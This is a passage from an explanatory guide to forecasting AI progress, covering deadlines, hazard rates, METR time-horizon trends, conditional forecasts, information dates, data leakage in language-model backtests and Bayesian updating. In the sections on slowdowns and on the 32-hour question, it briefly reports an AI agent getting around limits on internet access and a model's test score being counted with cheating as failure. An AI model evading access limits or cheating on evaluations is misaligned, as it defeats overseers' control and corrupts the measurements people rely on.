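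A deadline can also be so late that the measure wears out first. In late 2025 the same panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. (One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five.)

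Fourteen weeks after METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a notice warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't to bracket the model's ability, and it was running out of tasks the strongest models couldn't do. The essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* concludes that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of 2035 because nobody has yet built tests hard enough for that year's AI. For a deadline that far away, it's better to choose a target without a ceiling, such as what companies pay for AI, or one that experts will judge at the deadline.

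### Several deadlines for one target

Mayland's full answer to the Millennium question was 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. A reader who saw only the 2% would think he expected little from AI in mathematics, and one who saw only the 80% would not know how unlikely he thought success was by 2027.

Using several deadlines also separates disagreements about *when* AI will do something from disagreements about *whether* it will. If a second forecaster gave 40% by 2030 and 45% by 2040, she would agree with Mayland about 2030 but think that if AI hadn't done it by then, it probably wouldn't in the next ten years either.

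The probability that an event happens *by* a deadline must never fall as the deadline moves later, because anything that happens by 2027 has also happened by 2030. A forecaster who gives 35% by June and 30% by December has implied a probability of −5% for the second half of the year. People easily make this mistake when they answer the two questions on different days. The rule doesn't apply to the state of the world *on* a date. For example, the chance that a certain company has the best model could well be higher for June than for December.

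### Converting between deadlines

Sometimes a forecaster has a probability for one deadline and needs it for another. The simplest conversion uses the hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is *p* per year and stays constant, the probability that the event happens within *T* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

If an event has a 30% chance of happening each year, its chance of not happening in three years is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so its chance of happening is about 66%. Multiplying 30% by three gives 90%, which is too high because it adds the full 30% for the second and third years even though the event may already have happened. For half a year, the same method gives 1 − 0.7^0.5, or about 16%.

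If the hazard rate changes, the forecaster has to multiply the separate yearly chances that nothing happens.

| Chance in each year, if it has not happened yet | Within one year | Within two years | Within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 30%, 30% | 30% | 51% | 66% |
| 30%, 40%, 50% | 30% | 58% | 79% |
| 30%, 20%, 10% | 30% | 44% | 50% |

Hazard rates rise when something is building up towards the event. In Mayland's forecast, the yearly hazard is about 1% from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027, 15% from then until the end of 2030, and 10% over the next decade. Extending his first answer to 2040 at a constant 1% a year would give a probability of 14%, but he gave 80%.

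AI progress may be a case of rising hazard. METR found that AI's contribution to Anthropic's speed-up was growing over time, according to The Indian Express. In informal self-reports, employees with access to the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Still, a forecaster who believes even part of this should expect a milestone in AI research to be more likely in 2028, if it hasn't happened before then, than in 2027.

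A hazard rate can fall because an opportunity passes, as when a company drops a product it had nearly finished. It also falls when the forecaster is unsure what the rate is, because each year without the event makes the lower rates more likely. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that an event has a yearly hazard of 60% and a 50% chance that it is impossible. Her probability for the first year is 30%. A constant 30% hazard would give 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, over three years, but her probability is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or 47%. Most forecasts about AI involve this kind of uncertainty, so assuming a constant hazard will often give too high a probability for distant deadlines.

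### Reading a date off a trend

Forecasters often get their dates by extending a trend. One popular milestone is a 50% task horizon of 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that METR's researchers originally expected it between late 2028 and early 2031, if the trend continued. By May 2026 METR had credited the early version of Mythos with at least 16 hours. The number of doublings from there to a working month is

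log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4.

How long 3.4 doublings take depends on which doubling time is used. METR published three in January 2026, each fitted to models from a different period.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Date, counting from 8 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | About 660 days | Early March 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | About 440 days | Late July 2027 |
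| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 300 days | Early March 2027 |

The choice of fitting period moves the date by a year, and other choices move it less. METR's 95% confidence interval for the middle doubling time, 107 to 161 days, gives dates from May to November 2027. With METR's older set of tasks, the middle date would be about four months later. It would be 11 weeks earlier if Mythos could really manage 24-hour tasks in May, and seven weeks earlier if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. ErnestScribbler's reanalyses each changed the doubling time by less than 10%, and a 10% change would move the date by about six weeks. Poleg, who republishes METR's chart on his website, reports that a later fit gives doubling times of 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023, so the two fitting periods still give different results with newer data.

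The long series has more data, so a forecaster who uses it is less likely to mistake a lucky run for a change of pace. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, said only that the trend "may have accelerated since 2024". Lee pointed out in April 2026 that the apparent jump in recent months might be a statistical artefact, because the error bars on the latest models were so wide.

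The trends fitted since 2023 and since 2024 may also be too fast to extrapolate. Fithian found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as they lengthen from about 2 to 30 minutes, so models can cross that range quickly. Both fits include it, since GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in 2025.

But growth beyond the easy stretch has also been fast. METR added Claude 3.7 Sonnet to its tracker on 4 April 2025 and Mythos 399 days later. Between the two, the time horizon rose from one hour to at least 16, which is at least four doublings, or at least one every 100 days. This estimate is crude because it uses only two models, and the second was at the limit of the test, but it fits the two shorter doubling times much better than the long one.

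Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 shows how much the choice of trend can matter. Her median time horizon of 24 hours stayed close to the long-run trend. Two weeks later, METR published a doubling time of 89 days. At that pace, her starting point of about five hours would have grown to nearly 80 hours, about twice her 80th percentile.

The shorter doubling times are better supported for deadlines within about a year. They are riskier for distant deadlines, because fast growth has more time to slow. Mayland makes this point about driverless taxis, whose share of US ride-hailing trips he expects to double every year, from 2.2% in 2027 to 17.3% in 2030. One year without growth, perhaps because regulators reacted to an accident, would leave the 2030 share below 9%.

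A forecaster who can't decide between fitting periods can give each a weight. Suppose she gives 30% to the 89-day doubling time, 45% to 131 days and 25% to 196 days. Her probability that the working-month horizon arrives is then 30% by the end of June 2027, 75% by the end of 2027 and 100% by the middle of 2028. The 100% can't be right, because all three trends could break and METR might have no tasks long enough to measure a one-month horizon. She might lower the three probabilities to 25%, 60% and 75%.

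The same problem affects other trends. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding at the leading companies. They subtract one from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and assume that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses are a twofold speed-up now, a doubling time of five months and a twentyfold speed-up at the Automated Coder milestone. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings and puts the milestone in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic employees suggest a doubling time of only about two months, which would put it in the spring of 2027. But the two-month figure deserves little trust, because it comes from comparing a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool with a later average from a different survey.

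### Forecasts with a condition

In an informal poll on Fatebook, a website for recording predictions, METR staff forecast what the 50% task horizon would be by the end of 2026, conditional on METR reporting something analogous to its existing measure. This is a good conditional forecast because the condition concerns one organisation's publications and anyone can check it by the same date as the forecast. The condition also lets staff forecast AI's progress without guessing whether METR will keep the measure.

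If the condition isn't met, the forecast is void and isn't scored. If METR had dropped the measure, neither a staff member who answered 10 hours nor one who answered 100 would have received a score. If the condition is met, the usual scoring rules apply. They still reward honesty, because the forecaster's answer doesn't affect the chance that the forecast is void.

A forecaster who thinks a condition has a 2% chance of holding has little incentive to forecast carefully what would follow from it, because that forecast will rarely be scored. So a conditional forecast should come with a probability for the condition, which someone can always score. The condition also needs resolution criteria. For example, "something analogous" would probably include METR's November update, with its longer and more open-ended tasks, but without criteria somebody has to decide whether it does.

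Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as claims about causes. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that companies are more likely to pause training if progress is fast.

| | Chance of a pause | Chance of a milestone with a pause | Chance of a milestone without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Slow progress | 10% | 5% | 10% |

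A pause makes the milestone less likely in both rows. But her probability of the milestone, given a pause, is

(0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 52%,

while given no pause it is only 32%. Someone who saw just these two numbers might conclude that pausing speeds AI up. The 52% is higher because a pause is a sign that progress was fast. To estimate what a pause would *do*, she has to compare the last two columns within each row.

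### The panel's date for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 date for AGI is also conditional. It applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Multiplying each of the other percentiles by 80%, the calculation that gave 40% by 2050, turns the answers into a forecast with four deadlines.

| Deadline | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Chance overall |
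|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

These overall figures are approximate, because the expert in the middle on one question need not be in the middle on the other. Imagine a panel of three:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
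| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

The product of the two medians is 40%, but the median panelist's own probability of AGI by 2050 is 20%. With other answers, the product could be too low instead. The Forecasting Research Institute could avoid this error by multiplying each panelist's answers before taking the median, or by asking panelists for the overall probability.

The condition also cannot fail before 2100. If the panel agrees in 2045 that AGI exists, the institute can score the forecasts of the date that year. If the panel never agrees, somebody would have to keep it going until 2100, when the forecasts become void.

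### Assuming that nobody slows down

Many AI forecasts assume that neither governments nor companies deliberately slow development. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its forecasts made this assumption. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but the authors admit that they hadn't thought much about this and that some of them were assuming no slowdown. Their forecasts now apply only if development goes as fast as technically feasible, which they consider more informative than guessing at various degrees of slowdown.

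They published this on 16 August. On 18 August OpenAI announced it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. In late September, after one of its agents got around limits on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause most work with its most capable models, including testing them with tools.

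Read literally, the condition had failed almost at once. Losing two weeks shouldn't void a forecast for late 2027, but the condition doesn't specify how much lost time would be enough to do so. A better condition would have a threshold, such as "no law, agreement or company decision stops the leading company from training its most capable models for more than 90 days in total". The forecaster would then have to allow for shorter pauses as ordinary delays. A threshold matters more now that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

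It's also debatable whether the September pause was a deliberate slowdown. Halstead thinks that "epistemics and alignment" (roughly, whether AI systems reason soundly and do what their developers want) could become the bottleneck for the Automated Coder. If a company stops training because it can't keep its agents within bounds, some readers will see a choice to slow down and others an unsolved technical problem. A forecast that assumes the fastest feasible pace is void if the company chose to slow down, but may be wrong if a technical problem held it up.

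A forecast for AI developed "as fast as technically feasible" gives the probability of an outcome if nobody slowed down, whatever the pace of progress. In the example of the pause, that probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 45%. The probability after learning that nobody paused was 32%, because the absence of a pause is evidence of slow progress. Readers who want a plain probability can't get it by multiplying the forecast by the chance of no slowdown, since that calculation requires the second kind of probability. If slowdowns are likelier when AI is advancing quickly, using the first kind gives too high a total.

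### Early signs of distant outcomes

Forecasters can't score a forecast for 2050 soon enough to learn from it, so they add indicators, which are questions with short deadlines whose answers should help predict the distant outcome. One candidate is how often OpenAI's agents succeed at the company's own research tasks. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 the rate doubled on tasks of two to four hours and grew even faster on tasks of four to eight. A question about next April's rates would be a useful indicator if people who expect AI to take over research soon forecast different rates from people who don't, because the result would then be evidence about which group is right.

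The AI Futures Project uses its scenario *AI 2027* as a large set of indicators. In August it estimated that the world was moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Partly for this reason, he put his own forecast a month earlier than his model's. The pace estimate depends on which measures the project includes and how it combines them. Some of the scenario's predictions can't be reduced to a pace. For example, the scenario had China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026, which the project thinks has probably not happened.

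There is little evidence that people who forecast short-term AI questions well also do well on long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to see what the panelists who did best on questions like the LiveCodeBench one believe about other topics. That is sensible, but predicting next year's test scores may take different skills from predicting society in 2040.

The institute's panel hardly changed its long-term view after fast progress in AI. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. They may have been too slow to change their minds, or they may have reasonably thought that test scores are weak evidence of AI's effect on society.

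Indicators can also support different conclusions. Naam finds that the length of OpenAI's real tasks that its agents could do with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. It's best to write down in advance what each result would mean, because afterwards it is tempting to trust whichever indicator supports the forecast.

### The deadline and conditions of the 32-hour question

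The deadline is the end of 30 June 2027 in California, where METR is based. If a new model takes as long to reach the tracker as Mythos did, it has to come out by the end of May to count. A later deadline would allow more models to count, but METR's last set of tasks reached its limit in 14 weeks, and the new set may not last much longer than that.

The main forecast has no conditions, so the forecaster has to allow for the chance that a law or a company halts development. A pause might affect the measurement more than the models' ability, since OpenAI's September pause covered testing as well as training. The forecaster can add two conditional forecasts. The first applies if METR publishes at least one new figure that fits the rules, and she has already given it 66%. The second applies if no pause crosses the 90-day threshold.

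She should also give probabilities for two other deadlines. If the hazard is constant, a 60% chance over the seven months from the start of December 2026 implies 41% by the end of March 2027 and 82% by the end of December 2027. She gives 45% and 72% instead. Much of her probability of "no" comes from the possibility that METR's tasks are too short or that METR stops reporting horizons, and six more months would help little in either case.

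Given the trends, even these numbers may be low. Thirty-two hours is one doubling from 16, which takes 196 days at the slowest of METR's three rates. That rate would give about 70 hours by the deadline, while her median for a published figure is 44. She can defend the lower number because GPT-5.6 Sol managed only 11.3 hours in June when cheating counted as failure, and METR's newer tasks may be harder for AI. A forecaster who thinks those obstacles are minor should answer well above 60%.

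## Stating the information date

The forecaster's 60% for the 32-hour question reflects what she knew at the end of November 2026. A reader in March 2027 will know about models and measurements that she didn't, and has to set them aside to judge her fairly. To do that, the reader needs the information date, which is easy to confuse with three other dates.

### Four dates

A forecaster stops gathering evidence on one day, settles on a number that day or later, and may publish it much later. The figures she starts from often describe an earlier day than any of these. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of spring 2026, the dates for the question about the longest 80% task horizon were:

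| Date | In the survey |
|---|---|
| Day the baseline describes | 20 April 2026, when the longest horizon that METR had reported was 1.5 hours |
| Last evidence used | Any day up to 11 May, depending on the panelist |
| Forecast made | Any day from 20 April to 11 May |
| Forecast published | June 2026 |

METR published the Mythos figure on 8 May, which the Forecasting Research Institute points out was towards the end of the survey. Many panelists had probably already answered by then, but a reader who took June for the information date would think the experts predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year already knowing that Mythos had come close to it. Using the launch date for everyone would also be wrong, because a panelist who answered on 10 May could have seen the figure. If the institute published the day of each answer, readers could compare the forecasts from before and after 8 May.

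The baseline can also be misleading. By 20 April, the Mythos preview had been out for 13 days, but METR had not yet published a result for it. The 1.5-hour figure was for the best model METR had reported on, which was no longer the best model in existence.

When people repeat an old forecast, the forecast date becomes later than the information date. If a researcher works out a forecast in June and gives the same number in an interview in November, readers will assume he has taken the autumn's news into account, though he may not have thought about the question since June.

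### A survey that took 21 months to appear

According to Portfolio, AI Impacts collected the answers to its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* says the results come from the 2024 survey, but the rest of its headline, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", reads like current news. Someone who saw only the headline and the survey's 2042 date for HLMI might conclude that researchers had seen the fast progress of the past two years and still thought HLMI was 16 years away.

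The respondents had seen none of that progress. When they answered, the best model was OpenAI's o1, with a 50% task horizon of 41 minutes, according to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025). A year later METR's longest reported horizon was 2 hours 53 minutes, and in May 2026 it was at least 16 hours, more than 20 times o1's, although the figures come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* lists DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 among the models that did not exist at the start of 2025. GPT-6 Astra, which prompted talk that AGI had arrived, came out in the same month as the survey results.

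The invitation list was even older. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 1,580 respondents remained in the analysis. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to.

The old answers stayed in use while the new ones were unpublished. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, dated 31 October 2025 in the AI Impacts blog index, cites a 2023 median of 5% for the chance that advanced AI causes something like human extinction. Researchers who answered the general version of that question in December 2024 had given a median of 10%.

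It's better to cite an old survey's result with its date than to extrapolate it to the present. In December 2024, researchers' HLMI date was 2042, five years earlier than the date they gave in October 2023. At that rate, it would have reached about 2034 or 2035 by September 2026. But it had moved by only about a year between 2016 and 2022, so the recent rate is no guide to later changes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has much less of this problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys, and the institute reports the dates of each wave. Surveying the same panel repeatedly also makes it easier to separate the effect of new evidence from other differences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how hard this is with two unrelated groups. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience gave a mean probability of 50.5%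 that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. AI Impacts' respondents had given 16.2% in 2023. The paper lists the more than two years between the surveys as one likely reason for the difference. But the audience had also chosen to attend, and the question wording and answer format differed, so we can't tell how much of the 34-point difference comes from the later date.

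### Keep the figures as first published

An information date is of little use if the data have been revised since. In 2002 the energy company Enron drastically revised its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer hold the original figures. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, cite this as a known problem in finance. Anyone who tests an investment strategy on those databases is using earnings figures that no investor had at the time.

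METR's revisions can do the same to forecasts about AI. Suppose a forecaster in September 2025 expected the record to double from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to about four and a half hours. A reader who looks up GPT-5's horizon today finds the revised figure from January, 3 hours 34 minutes, and may think she predicted a rise of only a quarter. Revisions can also make a forecast look more accurate. Someone who guessed three and a half hours before GPT-5's release was far off by METR's first published figure, but almost exactly right by the revised one.

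Revisions can also change error bars. METR first gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes with an upper limit of more than 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The January revision lowered the upper limit to about 12 hours. A forecaster who allowed in early January that the model might already do 15-hour tasks was within the range METR had published at the time, but she now looks careless because 15 hours is outside the revised range.

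A figure can also become known only after the date it describes. METR published its first task horizons in 2025, so respondents to AI Impacts' December 2024 survey could not have known that o1's task horizon was 41 minutes.

The remedy is to save a copy of each important figure, with its source, the test version and the date the forecaster looked it up. Economists call such dated copies "vintages". The exact date can matter, as it did when METR corrected its figure for Claude Opus 4.6 on 3 March 2026.

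### Public and private information

Two people can have the same information date but very different information. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and saw scores of models the company had not released. An outsider who had read everything public up to 29 October would have the same information date without having seen those models.

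Outsiders did have some evidence. thezvi points out that about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put the speed-up in its AI development at 1.5 times or more in its document on Claude Opus 5.5, while the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But a published estimate is weaker evidence than the data behind it, because readers can't check how the company reached it.

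METR's report gave outsiders better second-hand evidence, because the conclusions came from an independent group, but it still gave them little of the data. According to Infobae, METR concedes that Anthropic's redactions force the public to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that the redactions limited how precisely METR could state its own estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and he accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check.

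Private information may partly explain why people inside and outside AI companies disagree. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. The company researchers may have seen things the academics had not, but people who already expect explosive growth may also be more likely to take jobs at these companies. We can't tell from the interviews how much each explanation contributes.

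A forecaster should therefore record what kind of information she used as well as its date:

| Kind of information | What to record |
|---|---|
| Public | The last day on which she looked for new evidence |
| Second-hand | Who saw the private evidence, when, and what they concluded from it |
| Private | What sort of evidence it was, such as scores of unreleased models, and its date, even if the contents have to stay secret |

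Someone with private information can also give two probabilities, one based on everything she knows and one based only on public evidence. Readers can then see how far the private evidence moved her. The public-only probability is hard to estimate without bias, though. If she knows that an unreleased model scored 90% on some test, public hints of a high score will seem more convincing to her than to an outsider.

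### Language models that may know the answer

This problem is harder for researchers who use language models as forecasters. They often run backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened as if from an earlier date. Backtests are quick because the outcomes are already available, but the model may also have access to those outcomes.

Information from after the stated date can enter a forecast through the model's training. A model's training cutoff is the date after which its developer says it learned nothing new, but Paleka and colleagues warn that developers offer cutoffs as guidance and don't guarantee them. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o. When the researchers told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. They concede that it may have guessed, since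 newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October. The model's release date is a safer limit. Instructing a model to ignore what it learned later doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge is too recent.

Later information can also leak in through search. Search engines let users exclude pages published after a certain date, but the pages' dates are often wrong. Paleka and colleagues restricted a search to January to September 2024 and got a page dated 14 January that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced in October. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) is dated 17 August 2023 but reports on a survey run that October. A filter that relied on the page's date would let a model forecasting as of September 2023 read about a survey that AI Impacts had not yet run.

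Search results can reveal later information even when every page is correctly dated, because today's search engine ranks the old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results featured the city's virology institute, which became prominent only with the COVID-19 pandemic. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that filters results by date, uses a language model to check the text of each result for later information, applies date limits to its other tools, and blocks websites that would reveal the outcome. These defences should catch many leaks, but none of them changes how the search engine ranks old pages.

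The question itself can also reveal the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher used that question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question had an answer by 2025, it had to be "no". A model that detected the backtest could infer this without any information about her death. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another revealed their answers by resolving early. In a third dataset, generated from news articles, even simple programs got more than 80% of the yes/no questions right by exploiting patterns in the questions. One question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

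### How much a leak is worth

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. A much better score on the earlier questions suggests that the model had memorised the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can wrongly flag a model for leakage. They scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no model could have memorised an outcome, and compared the older questions with the newer ones. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score relative to a crowd forecast. They attribute this to the model having more legitimate information about the period around its cutoff, which becomes outdated over time.

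They also prove that backtest scores alone can't reveal how much leakage helped, however many questions the tester adds. But a simple model of leakage shows why even a faint memory matters. Suppose a leak moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way from its honest value towards the actual outcome. The error shrinks to 1 − *w* of its former size, so the Brier score falls by a proportion of

1 − (1 − *w*)² = *w*(2 − *w*).

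An honest forecast of 40% for an event that happened gets a Brier score of 0.36. If a leak moves the forecast from 40% to 70%, halfway to certainty, the score falls to 0.09, a quarter of the original penalty. Leaks improve scores most on questions with surprising outcomes, which are also the questions that best distinguish good forecasters.

To measure the leakage, a tester can run the same questions on a second model whose training ended before any of them resolved. Suppose the average Brier score of the model under test worsens from 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff to 0.20 on later ones, while the older model's worsens from 0.19 to 0.22. If both scores would have worsened by 0.03 without leakage, leakage accounts for the other 0.05, and the first model's score on the early questions would have been about 0.17 without it. This overstates the leakage if the older model is too weak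 to benefit from recent knowledge. Another method looks for a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff, since memorised answers stop there while ordinary knowledge fades gradually. With such methods, Zhang and Stadie found one sign of leakage in leading models, and no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that had looked suspicious, though they could have missed smaller leaks.

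ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's public test of language models' forecasts, avoids the problem by using only questions that are unresolved when the models answer. Paleka and colleagues call this approach the gold standard, because an outcome can't leak before it exists. However, the results can take months or years, and models can still copy human forecasts. For example, people on Manifold had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and a model with search could have repeated the market's probability.

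If a language model forecasts without search, the information date is roughly its training cutoff, even if it produced the forecast a year later. Anyone who publishes a language model's forecast should therefore give the model's name, its stated training cutoff and the date it ran, and say whether it could search and whether its input included other people's forecasts.

### The information line of the 32-hour question

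| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Last evidence used | 30 November 2026 |
| Forecast made and published | 1 December 2026 |
| Baseline figures | Early Mythos: at least 16 hours, tested in March 2026 and published on 8 May. GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours with cheating as failure, published in June. Doubling times: published in January |
| Version of the figures | As METR's website showed them on 30 November, with saved copies |
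| Kind of information | Public and second-hand, including METR's reports of 5 and 20 November; nothing that Anthropic redacted |
| Language models | None |

The baseline date makes a large difference here. If the forecaster treated 16 hours as the state of AI on 1 December and applied METR's slowest doubling time, she would expect a 32-hour model in mid-June 2027, two weeks before the deadline. If she counted from 8 May, when METR published the figure, the same trend would reach 32 hours on 20 November 2026, before she made her forecast.

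## Deciding how far to move when evidence arrives

On 1 December 2026 the forecaster gave 60% for the 32-hour question, using evidence up to the day before. If a company announces a much stronger model on 10 December, she has to decide how far to raise her forecast, perhaps to 62% or to 85%. Bayes' rule lets her calculate the new probability once she has estimated how strong the new evidence is.

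### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that an event will happen divided by the probability that it won't. A forecast of 30% corresponds to odds of 3 to 7. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. Then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A likelihood ratio of 3 turns odds of 3 to 7 (30%) into odds of 9 to 7, and 9 / (9 + 7) is about 56%. The same evidence would take someone from 5% to 14%, or from 90% to 96%. Two people who agree on how strong the evidence is can therefore move by very different amounts because they started from different probabilities.

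To estimate the ratio, the forecaster asks how probable the evidence would be if the event were going to happen, and then how probable it would be if it weren't. People often skip the second question. For example, a company calling its new model its best ever is consistent with fast progress, but companies also say this when progress is slow, so the ratio is barely above 1.

For a measurement, the likelihood ratio depends heavily on the error bars. In a note on the limits of its task horizons, METR (2026) put its best estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the note's author had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The estimate is almost halfway between those two figures on a logarithmic scale, so its likelihood ratio for one over the other is about 1.

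Suppose METR later reports 28 hours for a model whose true horizon is either 16 or 32 hours, and that measurement errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the 95% error bars extend a factor of two in each direction, which the same note says has been typical, the reported result is about 3.3 times as likely if the true horizon is 32 hours as it is if the true horizon is 16. If the error bars extend a factor of four, the ratio drops to 1.3, and the report gives the forecaster little reason to update.

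It helps to settle the size of an update before the evidence arrives. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a researcher who doubted the 4x claim, and whose best guess was about 1.55x, worked out how far to update if it were true. The researcher's median for the Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years, and the median for a later milestone would move from five years away to about two and a half. Anyone who thinks those moves are too large can object before the claim is settled, when neither side knows which answer will favor it.

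### Reports that share a source

If two pieces of evidence are independent, the forecaster can multiply their likelihood ratios. Multiplying gives a badly wrong forecast when they only look independent. METR's report on Anthropic came out on 5 November, and within days a reader could have seen it in five news outlets. If the report has a likelihood ratio of 3 and she counts it five times, she multiplies her odds by 3⁵, or 243, and her forecast rises from 30% to 99%.

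Few people would make that mistake with news stories, but it has less obvious versions. On the same day, METR published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR also judged that Anthropic's public August report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Both findings came from the same investigation as the main report, with the same access to data.

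The right ratio for the review is how many times more probable it is if the event will happen than if it won't, given that the forecaster has already read the main report. Suppose the main report has a ratio of 3 and the review, on its own, would have a ratio of 2. Someone who has read the main report expects the review to say something similar whether or not the event will happen, so the review's ratio might now be only 1.1. The combined ratio is then 3.3 instead of 6.

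Other people's forecasts can also lead a forecaster to count the same evidence more than once. thezvi describes how the AI Futures Project, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Paul Christiano all revised their views in response to the METR report. A forecaster who updates on the report, and then again on each of their revisions, counts the report four times. She should update on their revisions only as far as they reflect something she didn't know or notice.

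By contrast, Naam's figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google depend little on Anthropic's data, so they should get close to their full weight in the other direction. Independent evidence like this is scarce because so much AI measurement comes from METR.

### When nothing happens

The probability that an event will happen by a fixed deadline should usually fall as time passes without it. Suppose someone gives an event a 30% chance of happening within a year, with a constant hazard rate. After six months without it, the chance that it happens in the remaining six is about 16%. After 11 months, it is about 3%. A forecaster who still says 30% with a month left is therefore too high by a factor of about ten, even if they haven't missed any news.

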